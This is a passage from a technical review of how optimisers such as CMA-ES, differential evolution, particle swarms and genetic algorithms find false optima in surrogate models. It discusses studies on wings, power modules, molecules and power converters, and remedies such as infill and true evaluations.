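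The spread of the distribution also acts as a safety margin. With a penalty weight of 50 and the same standard deviation, the best centre is at 1.11, because a centre closer to the predicted boundary at 0.90 would put too many beams on the wrong side. A beam of 1.11 is actually safe. But these algorithms shrink their distributions as they converge, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 the best centre near the boundary is 0.92. A distribution that narrow would score even better inside the pocket, if the search reached it.

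CMA-ES ranks its children instead of averaging their scores, so one lucky child can have some influence on the next generation. But if the best three beams are 0.22, 0.95 and 1.00 and have equal weight, the next generation centres on their mean, 0.72. That is far from the pocket, so most of the new beams will miss it.

Differential evolution builds each new design from the differences between existing ones. It picks three designs a, b and c, and calculates

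trial = a + F(b − c),

usually with F between 0.4 and 1. It then mixes the trial's variables with those of a fourth design, and the result replaces that fourth design only if it scores at least as well. With F = 0.8, beams of 1.4, 0.5 and 2.0 give a trial of 0.20, so three beams outside the pocket can produce one inside it. A beam in the pocket then stays in the population until a better-scoring one replaces it.

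### False optima in an evolution strategy

*On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff, 2000) examines what happens when an evolution strategy runs on a surrogate with false optima. *Approximate fitness functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2002), a patent application, describes experiments of this kind in detail.

One of their test problems was the two-variable Ackley function, which has many dips and a minimum of zero at the origin. To imitate data left over from an earlier project, they ran an evolution strategy on the true function and trained a small neural network on 600 of the points it visited. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), where the true value is about 8.8, and a new search on the network converged there. For the Rosenbrock function, they trained a network on 150 points from a similar run. This network flattened one arm of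 the curved valley and had its lowest point where the true values are very large.

These searches used a (3, 12) strategy, which discards its parents every generation, so elitism didn't cause their failure. Discarding parents can make a search lose a pocket of surrogate error that is narrow compared with the mutation steps, but it offers little protection when the surrogate is wrong over a whole region.

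With two variables, adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both networks. With twelve variables, Jin and Sendhoff added 450 random points to 1,000 from earlier runs. The networks fitted the training data well, but the search still converged to the wrong place on both functions.

### How many designs need a true evaluation

As a remedy, they proposed running true evaluations during the search. Jin (2005) calls this evolution control in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*. The algorithm can run true evaluations on some individuals in every generation, or on every individual in some generations. If it also retrains the surrogate on the results, evolution control is a form of infill.

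Jin and Sendhoff tested the first approach on the twelve-variable Ackley function, choosing at random which of the twelve children to evaluate and averaging over ten runs. Without retraining, evaluating five children per generation was enough to bring the reported best score close to the true score, but the search needed at least eight to get near the optimum and nine to converge reliably. With retraining, two were enough for an accurate score and about six for a good design.

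Getting an accurate score is easier than finding a good design. An engineer who runs two true evaluations per generation and retrains the surrogate will get an accurate score for the resulting design, but the design may still be mediocre.

Random checks work slowly because a single missed error can mislead selection. If the algorithm evaluates five of twelve children at random, each has a seven in twelve chance of going unchecked, and an unchecked child with a falsely good score can beat all the correctly scored ones. Jin and Sendhoff found that evaluating the children with the best predicted scores is much more efficient. Even so, Jin and Rasheed (2005), in *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, put the number of evaluations needed to guarantee correct convergence at about half the population.

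Checking only the top design may not be enough, as the beam example suggests. Once copies have filled the pocket, a true evaluation of the 0.20 beam gives it a large penalty, but a 0.21 beam still has its false score and now ranks first. The engineer has to test the copies one by one or retrain the surrogate and rescore the whole population.

Evaluating whole generations suits engineers who can run many simulations in parallel. Jin and Sendhoff suggest that, if the surrogate has false optima, more than half of the generations should use the simulator. To reduce that share when the surrogate is accurate, they divide the search into cycles and choose the number η of simulated generations in each cycle from the error E measured in the previous one:

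η = η_min + ⌊(E/E_max)(η_max − η_min)⌋

The brackets round down to a whole number, and E_max is the largest error the engineer will accept. If η can range from 1 to 7 and the error is 60% of E_max, the next cycle simulates four generations. If the error then falls to 20%, the one after simulates two. The rule uses the error only from where the population has just been, which is reasonable while the search moves in small steps. According to Jin's survey, a fixed schedule can make the search oscillate when the surrogate's error is large.

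They also weight the new training points by the shape of the current mutation distribution, so that the network fits best where the next children will probably land. On a turbine blade, this method ran for 185 generations with 874 calls to the flow simulator, enough for about 73 generations without a surrogate. The final pressure losses were 0.110 with the surrogate and 0.113 without it, and the outflow angles were nearly identical. Because the surrogate-assisted search had levelled off after about 120 generations, Jin and Sendhoff estimate that it saved over 30% of the computing time. The saving was modest, but they checked the search against the simulator throughout.

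### Which designs may become parents

It also matters what the algorithm does with the designs it hasn't simulated. Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005), in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, compared four schemes on ten-variable problems, with 1,200 true evaluations per run and 20 runs each. Three of the schemes simulated six of twelve children in every generation and let the others compete on predicted scores. They differed in which six they chose:

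- the children with the best predicted scores
- the child nearest the centre of each of six clusters
- the child with the best predicted score in each cluster

The fourth scheme, pre-selection, produced 24 children and used the surrogate to pick the 12 most promising. It then simulated all 12 and chose the parents only from those.

On a simple bowl-shaped function, every scheme except the first did significantly better than a plain evolution strategy with no surrogate. None did significantly better on the Rosenbrock function. On the Ackley function, results varied widely from run to run for every scheme except pre-selection, which beat the plain strategy in almost all 20 runs. Gräning and colleagues conclude that pre-selection is the most stable of the four.

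A likely reason is that pre-selection prevents a design from becoming a parent on the basis of a false score. If the surrogate ranks the beam of 0.20 highly, the simulator gives that beam a large penalty before the algorithm picks the parents, and the mistake wastes one simulation. The scheme can still lose good designs that the surrogate ranks too low. It also doesn't reduce the number of simulations per generation, so any saving has to come from starting with better children.

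Jin's survey describes a similar idea, in which the surrogate guides only the initial population, crossover or mutation. The algorithm might generate several mutations and keep the one with the best predicted score. Because the choice would otherwise be random, even an inaccurate surrogate usually helps, though Jin notes that the benefit may be small.

### When the whole predicted front is wrong

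Many engineering problems have several objectives, and the aim is to find the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. NSGA-II is a widely used elitist genetic algorithm for such problems. It merges parents and children and keeps the designs that no others beat on every objective, favouring those in less crowded parts of the front.

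A false prediction can distort a front by displacing good designs. Suppose that circuits A and B have the same error in output voltage, but A has a ripple, or unwanted fluctuation, of 0.02 and B has a ripple of 0.05. If the surrogate predicts a ripple of 0.01 for B, NSGA-II ranks B above A and may discard A.

In *EngiBench*, Felten, Apaza and colleagues (2025) tested NSGA-II on a surrogate for a power converter. The design has ten variables: six capacitances, three inductances and the fraction of time the switches are on. The objectives were to bring the ratio of output to input voltage close to 0.25 and to minimise ripple. They trained the surrogate on 70% of a dataset of 13,824 simulated circuits.

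To build the surrogates, Felten and colleagues took logarithms of the outputs to reduce the effect of extreme values, tuned the neural networks by Bayesian optimisation, and averaged seven networks for each output. They then ran NSGA-II ten times, with 500 designs for 100 generations, and simulated the designs on the predicted fronts.

In all ten runs, the simulated front differed from the predicted one. A test of whether the two sets of points came from the same distribution gave p = 0.001 each time, the lowest value possible with 1,000 random shuffles. Averaging several networks reduces errors that vary between them but not errors they all share, and Felten and colleagues conclude that it did not remove the bias.

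Felten and colleagues mainly blame the failure on the ripple, which can change abruptly as diodes and switches change state. The data contain too few circuits with very large ripples for the networks to learn the pattern. A lack of data at the corners of the design space doesn't explain the failure, because a third of the dataset consisted of circuits with every capacitance and inductance at its minimum or maximum, in all 512 combinations.

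The test is limited evidence about genetic algorithms. It compared objective values but not constraint violations, and no other optimiser searched the same surrogate. A surrogate that was equally inaccurate everywhere would also have failed, so the p-values don't distinguish errors that the search exploited from ordinary ones. The final check was quick, since each simulation took about two-thirds of a second. At that rate, simulating 500 designs would take less than six minutes.

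### How a swarm moves

In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a particle with a position x and a velocity v. The program stores the best position that each particle has found, p, and the best that any particle has found, g (not to be confused with the constraint). At every step it updates each particle by

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

The first term keeps a fraction w of the old velocity, typically around 0.7. The second pulls the particle towards its own best position, and the third towards the shared best. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of these pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

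Suppose one particle has landed in the pocket and the shared best position is now 0.20. Another particle is at rest at 1.4, which is also its own best position, so only the third term is nonzero. If c₂r₂ is 0.75, its velocity becomes 0.75 × (0.20 − 1.4) = −0.9, and it moves to 0.5 in a single step.

The table continues the example with w = 0.7 and both pulls fixed at 0.75, although in practice they vary at random.

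| Step | Velocity | New thickness | Predicted ĝ | Particle's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.91 |

The first two positions have large penalties, so the particle's own best stays at 1.40. The surrogate predicts that the third is a new best, but a beam of 0.91 is slightly too thin. The particle will now move back and forth between two designs that the surrogate wrongly predicts are feasible.

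A penalty does little to stop this movement because it affects only which positions the program stores, so a particle can land among the penalised beams and keep moving.

### Shared bests, lost diversity and boundaries

How fast a false best spreads depends on the swarm's topology, meaning which particles share information. In the standard global version, every particle responds to a new best at the next step. In a ring, each particle uses only the best position known to itself and its two neighbours, so a new best spreads one place in each direction per step. With 20 particles, it takes ten steps to reach the far side.

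That delay lets other particles explore elsewhere, and an engineer who simulates several of their best positions might find a sound design among them. But if the surrogate stays frozen and the search runs long enough, the particles in the ring still tend towards the same false optimum, because no other position has a better score.

As the particles gather, the differences p − x and g − x shrink, and so do the velocities. A particle at rest on the shared best, with its own best there too, stays there. If the engineer simulates the best design only after the swarm has collapsed, the swarm can barely search elsewhere and usually needs a restart. Genetic algorithms have the same problem once copies of one design fill the population, though mutation keeps a little variety.

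Retraining the surrogate during the search causes an extra problem for swarms, because the stored bests keep their old scores unless the program recalculates them. If the shared best is still recorded as a feasible beam with a cost of 0.20, it will keep attracting particles even if the retrained surrogate would reject it.

Large velocities can also carry particles out of the permitted range. A common fix is clamping, which sets any variable that overshoots to its limit. If the lower limit is 0, a particle at 0.5 with a velocity of −0.9 would land at −0.4, so clamping moves it to 0. The more variables there are, the more particles this affects. If each of thirteen variables has an independent 10% chance of overshooting, about three-quarters of the particles end up with at least one variable exactly on its limit.

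Random and Latin hypercube samples almost never contain designs exactly on a limit, so the surrogate has to extrapolate there. Yeh's stress surrogate, for example, was too optimistic at the edges of the design space. If one of these designs wrongly gets a good score from the surrogate, it becomes a stored best and pulls other particles to the edge. Bouncing particles back into the range puts fewer of them on the limits, although the best design is sometimes there.

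### A swarm with an unreliable leader

Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, measured how much a false shared best can harm a swarm's search. They designed surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each surface repeats a pattern of 18 × 18 pixels, which are either metal or empty. Symmetry leaves 45 independent choices, which give about 35 trillion possible designs.

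Simulating 10,000 random surface patterns took about two months, and a neural network was trained on 8,000 of them. The goal was to match one of two target profiles between 20 and 30 GHz, either band-pass (transmitting a range of frequencies) or band-stop (blocking one). A run succeeded if it found a pattern whose simulated profile differed from the target by less than 0.1 on average. The network's average test error was between 0.02 and 0.03, which looks accurate enough for the task.

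Since a pixel can't be partly metal, the swarm converts each velocity v into a probability of metal, 1/(1 + e^(−3v)). If a particle with zero velocity has no metal at a pixel where the shared best does, a pull of 0.75 makes the chance of metal there at the next step about 90%.

Xue and colleagues ran every version of the search 100 times for 30 steps. In most runs of the standard version, the predicted error fell below 0.05, but few of the designs met the target in simulation.

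| What attracted the particles | Band-stop successes | Band-pass successes |
|---|---|---|
| Own and shared bests, scored by the surrogate | 10% | 0% |
| Own bests only, scored by the surrogate | 28% | 99% |
| Own bests only, scored by ensemble uncertainty | 24% | 99% |
| Own bests only, scored by physics-informed uncertainty | 23% | 96% |
| Own bests only, scored by the simulator | 79% | 100% |
| Staged search with physics-informed uncertainty | 45% | 100% |
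| Staged search with ensemble uncertainty | 52% | 100% |

With the same surrogate, removing the shared best raised the success rate on the band-pass task from 0% to 99%. Xue and colleagues see this as evidence that false leaders had misled the swarm. But the comparison also changed which designs they simulated. In the standard version, they recorded the shared best at each step, and it often stays the same for many steps. Without a shared best, they recorded the best-scoring particle in the current swarm, so the final check could cover up to 30 different designs.

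Those extra attempts probably account for some of the improvement, especially on the band-pass task, where many of the random training patterns were already close to the 0.1 threshold. Versions that guided the particles by uncertainty alone did about as well, which also suggests that simulating a varied set of designs was enough.

The band-stop results give clearer evidence about the value of true evaluations. Neither version used a shared best, and replacing the surrogate's scores with the simulator's raised the success rate from 28% to 79%. It also lengthened a run from 36 seconds to about 24 minutes.

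The staged search simulates only one particle per step. For the first ten steps, uncertainty guides the swarm. After that, every simulated design attracts the particles, and designs with better true results attract them more strongly. If two steps pass without an improvement, uncertainty guides the swarm again until a better design appears. Xue and colleagues never retrain the network, so the simulations correct the swarm's direction but not the surrogate.

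They compared two ways of estimating uncertainty. The ensemble version uses the disagreement between ten networks. The physics-informed version checks whether one network's predictions obey a physical law. At these surfaces, the transmission T and reflection R, which are complex numbers, must satisfy

1 + Re(R) = Re(T) and Im(R) = Im(T).

The uncertainty is the total amount by which the predictions break these two equations. If the network predicts Re(R) = −0.9 and Re(T) = 0.3, the first equation requires Re(T) to be 0.1, so that part of the uncertainty is 0.2. This measure can't detect a wrong prediction that satisfies both equations. For example, if the network predicts −0.9 and 0.1 when the true values are −0.2 and 0.8, the measured uncertainty is zero.

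On 1,000 test patterns, both measures had rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 with the network's actual error, but those patterns were random rather than selected by a search. The results of the two staged searches didn't differ significantly. The main advantage of the physics-informed version was speed, as it averaged 158 seconds per run against 444 for the ensemble.

According to the abstract, physics-informed uncertainty raised the success rate to over 50%, but on the band-stop task the ensemble version reached that rate and the physics-informed version reached 45%. It is also unclear how the uncertainty guided the particles, because the text describes them moving towards designs with high uncertainty, while the printed algorithms keep the design with the lowest. The gain over the standard swarm is large either way, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from the uncertainty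 measure and how much from using simulator results during the search.

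## Experiments that run several optimisers on the same problem

A fair test of whether some optimisers exploit surrogate errors more than others would give each the same surrogate, number of queries and access to true evaluations. Four studies, on wings, power modules, molecules and power converters, each meet some of these conditions. They suggest that an optimiser's access to true evaluations matters more than its search method, but none is controlled well enough to settle the question.

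### Wings: what simulator results change

In WingBench, each wing has 38 variables, and its score is its lift-to-drag ratio averaged over three speeds. Yang and colleagues set three tasks, with a low, nominal or high load on the wing, and ran each method ten times on each. A method could simulate 32 wings, one after another, before recommending one. The recommendation is valid if the simulator returns a score for it at all three speeds.

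Three of the methods search with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that learns the shape of its own steps:

- The version without feedback spends all 4,096 queries on the learned aerodynamic model, keeps the 64 best wings in an archive, and simulates the top 32 in order of predicted score.
- The selection-only version builds its archive the same way, but uses each simulator result to decide which archived wing to simulate next.
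- The full-feedback version alternates 128 queries with one simulation, and the results steer the search itself.

A fourth method also uses full feedback but replaces CMA-ES with differential evolution. The fifth, the Bayesian optimiser SMAC3, fits a Gaussian process to the simulator results alone. It starts from eight spread-out wings and chooses the other 24.

With full feedback, the search maximises

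log p(x) + log s(x) + δ(x) + small bonuses for uncertainty,

where s is the learned model's predicted score, δ corrects for that model's usual error, and p is the estimated probability that the simulation will succeed. Leaving out δ and the bonuses, a wing with a predicted ratio of 34 and a 20% chance of success is worth 6.8. A wing with a predicted ratio of 30 and an 80% chance is worth 24, so the search prefers it.

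The table gives the number of valid final recommendations out of ten, with their mean lift-to-drag ratio in brackets.

| Method | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, selection only | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, full feedback | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Differential evolution, full feedback | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |
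| SMAC3 | 9 (10.56) | 7 (17.00) | 6 (12.82) |

Using the results only to choose among archived wings left the number of valid recommendations at 9 out of 30. Using them to guide the search raised it to 26, a gain of 57 percentage points (95% interval 37 to 77). Where both kinds of search gave a valid wing, the full-feedback wing's ratio was only about 0.35 lower, or roughly 1%.

The archived wings tended to fail together. At low load, the two archive methods requested 640 simulations in total, and none returned a score. Wings from a converged search resemble one another, so if the software can't build a mesh around one, it probably can't for the others.

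Yang and colleagues also graded the wing that each method would have recommended before its first simulation. For CMA-ES without feedback, that wing came from a complete search on a frozen surrogate, and the simulator returned a score for only 7 of the 30 wings. Those seven were very good, averaging 33.19 at nominal load and 32.03 at high load, and the 32 simulations that followed barely improved on them. The surrogate was therefore a good guide to quality among the wings the simulator could handle, but it often led the search to wings the simulator could not handle.

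Once any wing it has simulated has a score, each of the five methods recommends the best one it has simulated. An invalid final recommendation therefore means that all 32 simulations failed. Over all checkpoints, Yang and colleagues graded 493 recommendations that the methods had not simulated, and only 62 (one in eight) were valid. This rate makes the methods look worse than they are, because most of these recommendations came from runs in which every simulation so far had failed.

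The 57 points reflect more than the effect of the 32 simulations. The full-feedback search spreads its queries over the whole run instead of using them all at the start. It also starts with estimates of p and δ fitted to 62 earlier simulations, which influence it from the first generation, whereas the archive methods search on the raw prediction. The comparison shows the value of using true results to guide the search, including results obtained before it began.

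### Wings: how much the movement rule matters

CMA-ES and differential evolution with full feedback differ only in how they generate new wings. CMA-ES found better wings at nominal and high load. It did worse at low load, where only 4% of its simulations returned a score, compared with 29% for differential evolution. Yang and colleagues suggest that differential evolution keeps useful alternatives when CMA-ES narrows its search too much. The low-load result is uncertain because there were only ten runs per task, and six successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

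Changing the movement rule changed the number of valid recommendations by 4 out of 30, while letting feedback steer CMA-ES changed it by 17 out of 30. The movement rule had a larger effect on quality, changing the lift-to-drag ratio by up to 4.6 points.

SMAC3's results are weak evidence about Bayesian optimisation on a surrogate, because it had neither the learned model nor the 62 earlier results. It had to learn a function of 38 variables from 32 simulations, many of which failed. It also gave every failure the same penalty value, which creates a sudden jump that a Gaussian process fits poorly. Even so, 36% of its low-load simulations returned a score, more than for any method that used the learned model. SMAC3 didn't use that model, so the model's errors couldn't affect its search, but the wings it found were poor.

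Separate classifiers trained to predict failures did not transfer well to the wings the optimisers proposed. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 wings from the original dataset and measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. In cross-validation, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.71. On the 3,840 simulations run for the four methods that used the learned model, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.75. At low load, none of the three classifiers did meaningfully better than guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5.

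Yang and colleagues also gave the tasks to AI agents built on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could query the learned model, study the original dataset and write their own code. Before any simulation, 64 of the agents' 90 recommended wings were valid, compared with 7 to 13 out of 30 for each of the four numerical methods that used the learned model. The agents' wings had more modest ratios, averaging 28 to 29 at nominal load. In one run, an agent noticed that the learned model's predictions were too high and added a penalty for distance from the dataset. The next wing's ratio was 33.40, up from 33.15. These results don't rank agents against optimisers, because the agents had different prior information from the optimisers, and Yang and colleagues did not match or fully measure the computation each method used.

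### What a failed simulation proves

A simulation can fail even if the wing is physically possible. Before calculating the airflow, the software has to fill the space around the wing with a mesh of small cells. In 2,107 of the 3,583 failures in the five-method comparison, the mesh generator stopped without producing a mesh. Most of these were crashes, typically after about two minutes.

Yang and colleagues reran the original meshing program on 1,913 wings that had failed at this stage, and 1,912 failed again. When they changed the number of mesh layers from 81 to 129, the program produced an acceptable mesh for 605 of them. Many of the failures therefore depended on a software setting, and some of those wings might be good designs.

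Time limits on meshing or the airflow calculation accounted for 31% of all failures, and some of these simulations could succeed on faster computers. If every such case is treated as unknown, the share of simulations that return a score is between 53% and 66% for CMA-ES with full feedback and between 21% and 43% without feedback, so feedback helps even in the worst case. The range for SMAC3 is 26% to 55%, which overlaps with both.

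An invalid wing is therefore not quite a false feasible design, because the simulator's verdict is partly about the simulator.

### Power modules: different searches, the same errors

Yeh gave several optimisers the same frozen surrogates and used them to minimise warping, stress in the ceramic layer and strain in the solder of a power module, all at once. The only restrictions were upper and lower limits on each layer's thickness, so there was no penalty and no learned constraint.

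The main contender was simplified swarm optimisation, which, unlike standard particle swarm optimisation, has no velocity. It updates a design one variable at a time. It copies the value from a leading design with probability 0.4, copies it from the best version of the design so far with probability 0.3, keeps the current value with probability 0.2, or draws a new one at random with probability 0.1. A false leader's values would therefore spread by copying, much as they do in a genetic algorithm.

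Yeh compared the simplified swarm with NSGA-II and a standard multi-objective particle swarm, giving each 30 runs of 20,000 surrogate evaluations. The measure was hypervolume, the volume of objective space that a front's designs beat, so larger is better. In the planned analysis, the simplified swarm scored 1.1094, NSGA-II 1.1045 and the particle swarm 0.5607.

Much of that difference came from two problems in the comparison. The simplified swarm's results were the best designs from its whole run, while NSGA-II's came only from its last population, and the particle swarm program departed from the published algorithm. After Yeh corrected both problems, the simplified swarm and NSGA-II were almost level, at 1.1094 and 1.1092, and the particle swarm was slightly behind at 1.0867.

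Both leading methods often produced designs near the edges of the design space. At least one thickness was within 1% of its limit in 82% of the simplified swarm's final designs and 69% of NSGA-II's, compared with about 6% expected for random designs. This doesn't by itself indicate error, since the design with the least warping lay in a corner and its predicted warping was within 1% of the simulated value. That design also beat the best one in the original database by 4.8%.

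The stress surrogate's errors were larger. The table gives them for two designs from each method, the one with the best balance of the three objectives and the one with the lowest predicted stress. A negative error means the surrogate was too optimistic. Yeh repeated the search after each infill round.

| Design | Original surrogate | After one infill round | After two infill rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
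| Simplified swarm, best balance | −16.5% | −1.2% | not selected |
| NSGA-II, best balance | −13.4% | +2.5% | not selected |
| Simplified swarm, lowest stress | −26.3% | −10.3% | −9.8% |
| NSGA-II, lowest stress | −26.0% | −10.4% | −9.6% |

Two quite different movement rules found nearly the same designs and errors when searching the same surrogate. Infill removed most of the error for the balanced designs and more than half of it for those with the lowest predicted stress, where the second round added little. It barely improved the simplified swarm's lowest-stress design, whose simulated stress was 12.99 megapascals before infill and 12.89 after two rounds.

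The faulty version of the particle swarm is an accidental test of a weaker search. Almost none of its final designs were near a limit, and the stress predictions for the ones Yeh simulated were off by 10% to 14%, compared with 26%. But its lowest-stress design had a simulated stress of 18.2 megapascals, against about 13 for the stronger methods. Here the stronger methods found better designs, unlike in the beam example, where the better optimiser returned the worse beam. This fits the ordinary form of the optimiser's curse, in which more search still helps but by less than predicted.

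Part of the remaining 10% error in the lowest-stress designs may come from the simulation itself. On a finer mesh, the simulated stress of four designs changed by −16% to +15%, because the program averages stress over the calculation points near the surface, and those points depend on the mesh.

### Molecules: a search that fooled its classifier, or a bad classifier

In drug design, the surrogate is often a classifier that predicts whether a molecule acts on a biological target. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether an optimiser would find molecules that really act on the target or only ones that the classifier scores highly. They had no laboratory results for the new molecules, so they used other classifiers as a check.

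The experiment used data on three targets, EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and each dataset was split in half. A random forest trained on the first half served as the frozen surrogate. It scores a molecule by the share of its decision trees that predict activity. One control forest was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and another on the second half. If a molecule is truly active, all three forests should score it highly.

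Three optimisers then searched for high-scoring molecules:

- A genetic algorithm mutated and recombined the molecules' structures.
- A particle swarm moved through a numerical space in which a neural network had encoded molecules as points.
- A recurrent neural network wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the program repeatedly retrained it on its own best outputs.

With all three optimisers, the surrogate's score rose much further than the control scores, which levelled off and sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, the gap was larger for the control trained on the second half of the data than for the one that differed only in its random seed. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimisers were exploiting quirks of one particular model and its training data. They recommended stopping a search when the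 control scores stop rising. However, the surrogate then cannot be trained on the second half of the data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that nobody had checked whether the three classifiers agreed on ordinary molecules. The datasets were small and unbalanced:

| Target | Molecules | Active molecules |
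|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 |

Splitting the EGFR data in half leaves each classifier with only about 20 active molecules to train on. Two such classifiers can perform equally well overall and still give their highest scores to different molecules.

To test this, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training and added close chemical variants of those molecules to get smoother statistics. The classifiers already disagreed on this held-out set, though no optimiser had produced any of its molecules. For the molecules that the surrogate scored highest, its scores differed from those of the control, trained on the other half of the data, by about 0.3 on average. On EGFR, the highest-scoring molecules had surrogate scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and control scores below 0.2.

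They then estimated how low the control scores should be if the search did nothing except find molecules with high surrogate scores. For each stage of a search, they used the control scores of held-out molecules with similar surrogate scores to calculate the range that should contain 95% of control scores. The control scores in the searches never fell below this range. High-scoring held-out molecules for EGFR and DRD2 also resembled the first half of the data more than the second, a pattern that Renz and colleagues had taken as further evidence of exploitation.

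Langevin and colleagues also ran the three optimisers on two tasks they had designed so that the classifiers would agree from the start. One used a fourth target, ALDH1. From 464 molecules they selected 173 with a common core and matched 128 of these into similar pairs. They split each pair between the two halves of the data, so each classifier trained on 64 molecules, 18 of them active. The other task reused the JAK2 data, with forests of 200 trees instead of 100. Every final branch also had to contain at least three molecules instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise single molecules. On both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the surrogate's.

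The reply makes a good case that the optimiser's curse is enough to explain the gap, even without an unusually sophisticated search. The curse affects a held-out molecule picked for its high score just as it affects a generated one.

The disappearance of the gap doesn't show that the optimisers exploited nothing. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, although their conclusions blame the classifiers more firmly. The expected ranges are based on few high-scoring molecules, and no held-out EGFR molecule scored above about 0.6, so there is no comparison for searches that score higher. In the two new tasks, Langevin and colleagues changed the data or the forests, but they also started the searches from the held-out set instead of a random sample from a large public database. They argue that starting from a different kind of molecule builds a mismatch into the experiment. That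 may be right, but because the starting molecules changed too, the disappearance of the gap can't be credited to better classifiers alone.

The surrogate's score for a chosen molecule is inflated under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the classifier is at fault, better data and a less flexible model should help, but if the search is leaving the region where the classifier works, researchers have to restrain the search.

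Agreement between classifiers is also weak evidence that their scores are correct. On the two new tasks, where the scores agreed, the recurrent network still produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three classifiers were trained on data from the same source and used the same representation of molecules, so they could all be wrong about the same molecule.

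### Power converters: penalties on two predictions

*Optimal Parameter Design for Power Electronic Converters* (Mahajan, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest set of optimisers on a problem with an explicit penalty. The goal was to design a half-bridge converter with high efficiency and a temperature of no more than 125 °C. The design has nine variables, including voltage, switching frequency and the thermal resistance of the heat sink.

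A neural network trained on 30,000 simulated designs classifies each design as feasible or infeasible, and a second model trained on the same data predicts its efficiency and temperature, with a prediction interval. The optimiser penalises each design according to the classifier's confidence and the width of that interval. The penalty is soft, so a design that the classifier rejects with low confidence can stay in the search.

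Mahajan and colleagues compared their modified genetic algorithm with a standard one, a particle swarm, simulated annealing, tabu search and stochastic hill climbing. They judged each by convergence speed, running time and the quality of the final design. These criteria can't show which optimiser returns the most false feasible designs, because a search that quickly finds a false optimum would do well on convergence speed and running time, and also on design quality if the surrogate supplies the quality score.

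The penalty on uncertainty can be positive for a false feasible design, whereas a penalty on predicted violation cannot. But the second model was trained only on feasible designs, so its data included no temperatures above 125 °C and it has little basis for predicting one. If the classifier wrongly accepts a design that overheats, the second model will probably predict an acceptable temperature too, which makes the two checks less independent than they look.

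### The missing comparison

None of these studies runs Bayesian optimisation, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm on one frozen surrogate and checks all three results with true evaluations. WingBench has no particle swarm, and its Bayesian optimiser has no learned model. Yeh's study has no Bayesian optimiser and no learned constraint. The molecule studies have no true evaluations of the new molecules, and no Bayesian optimiser is listed for the power converter. Yang and colleagues mention a related benchmark, ShapeBench (2026), that comes closer to this. It searches on surrogates and uses the simulator, where one is available, only to verify the final designs.

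The wing figures in the table count final recommendations for which the simulator returned no score. This is the closest available equivalent to a rate of false feasible designs. A dash marks a row with no figure to compare.

| Problem and optimiser | Surrogate | Penalty or constraint rule | Access to truth | Failed final designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings: CMA-ES, no feedback | Learned aerodynamic model | None | 32 simulations, which don't affect the search | 21 of 30 |
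| Wings: CMA-ES, selection only | Same | Chance of success affects which archived wing to simulate | 62 earlier simulations and 32 new ones | 21 of 30 |
| Wings: CMA-ES, full feedback | Same | Chance of success affects the whole search | Same | 4 of 30 |
| Wings: differential evolution, full feedback | Same | Same | Same | 0 of 30 |
| Wings: SMAC3 | Gaussian process fitted to its own simulations | Fixed penalty for each failure | 32 simulations | 8 of 30 |
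| Power modules: simplified swarm, NSGA-II, particle swarm | Support vector regression | Limits on thickness only | 60 simulations before the search, then checks of selected designs and two infill rounds | No learned constraint to break |
| Molecules: genetic algorithm, particle swarm, recurrent network | Random forest | None | Existing activity data only; other classifiers as controls | — |
| Power converter: two genetic algorithms, particle swarm and three others | Neural-network classifier and a probabilistic regression model | Soft penalty based on classifier confidence and prediction interval | 30,000 simulations before the search | — |

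## Ways to keep the search away from false feasible designs

Switching optimisers is an unreliable defence, because competent searches tend to find the same errors whatever method they use. Yeh's two leading optimisers found the same errors on the power modules. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports something similar for planners that choose actions using a learned model of their environment. With ten-step plans, predicted returns exceeded actual returns by 2.05 to 2.19 for every planner, whether it followed gradients or sampled at random.

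More dependable remedies check the search against true evaluations, restrict the region it can explore, make the surrogate's predictions more conservative, or test the designs it returns.

### Checking designs during the search

Infill works with any optimiser, as long as the engineer also tests the final design. Ma and Zhao turn this into a rule that the engineer may use predictions to choose which designs to test next, but must use only true evaluations to pick the winner, decide when to stop and report performance. They prove that under this rule the conclusions are correct with the probability the engineer chose, however bad the surrogate is, so a bad one can only waste evaluations. In their counterexample, a program that records predictions as if they were measurements picks the worse of two designs every time, without running any true evaluations.

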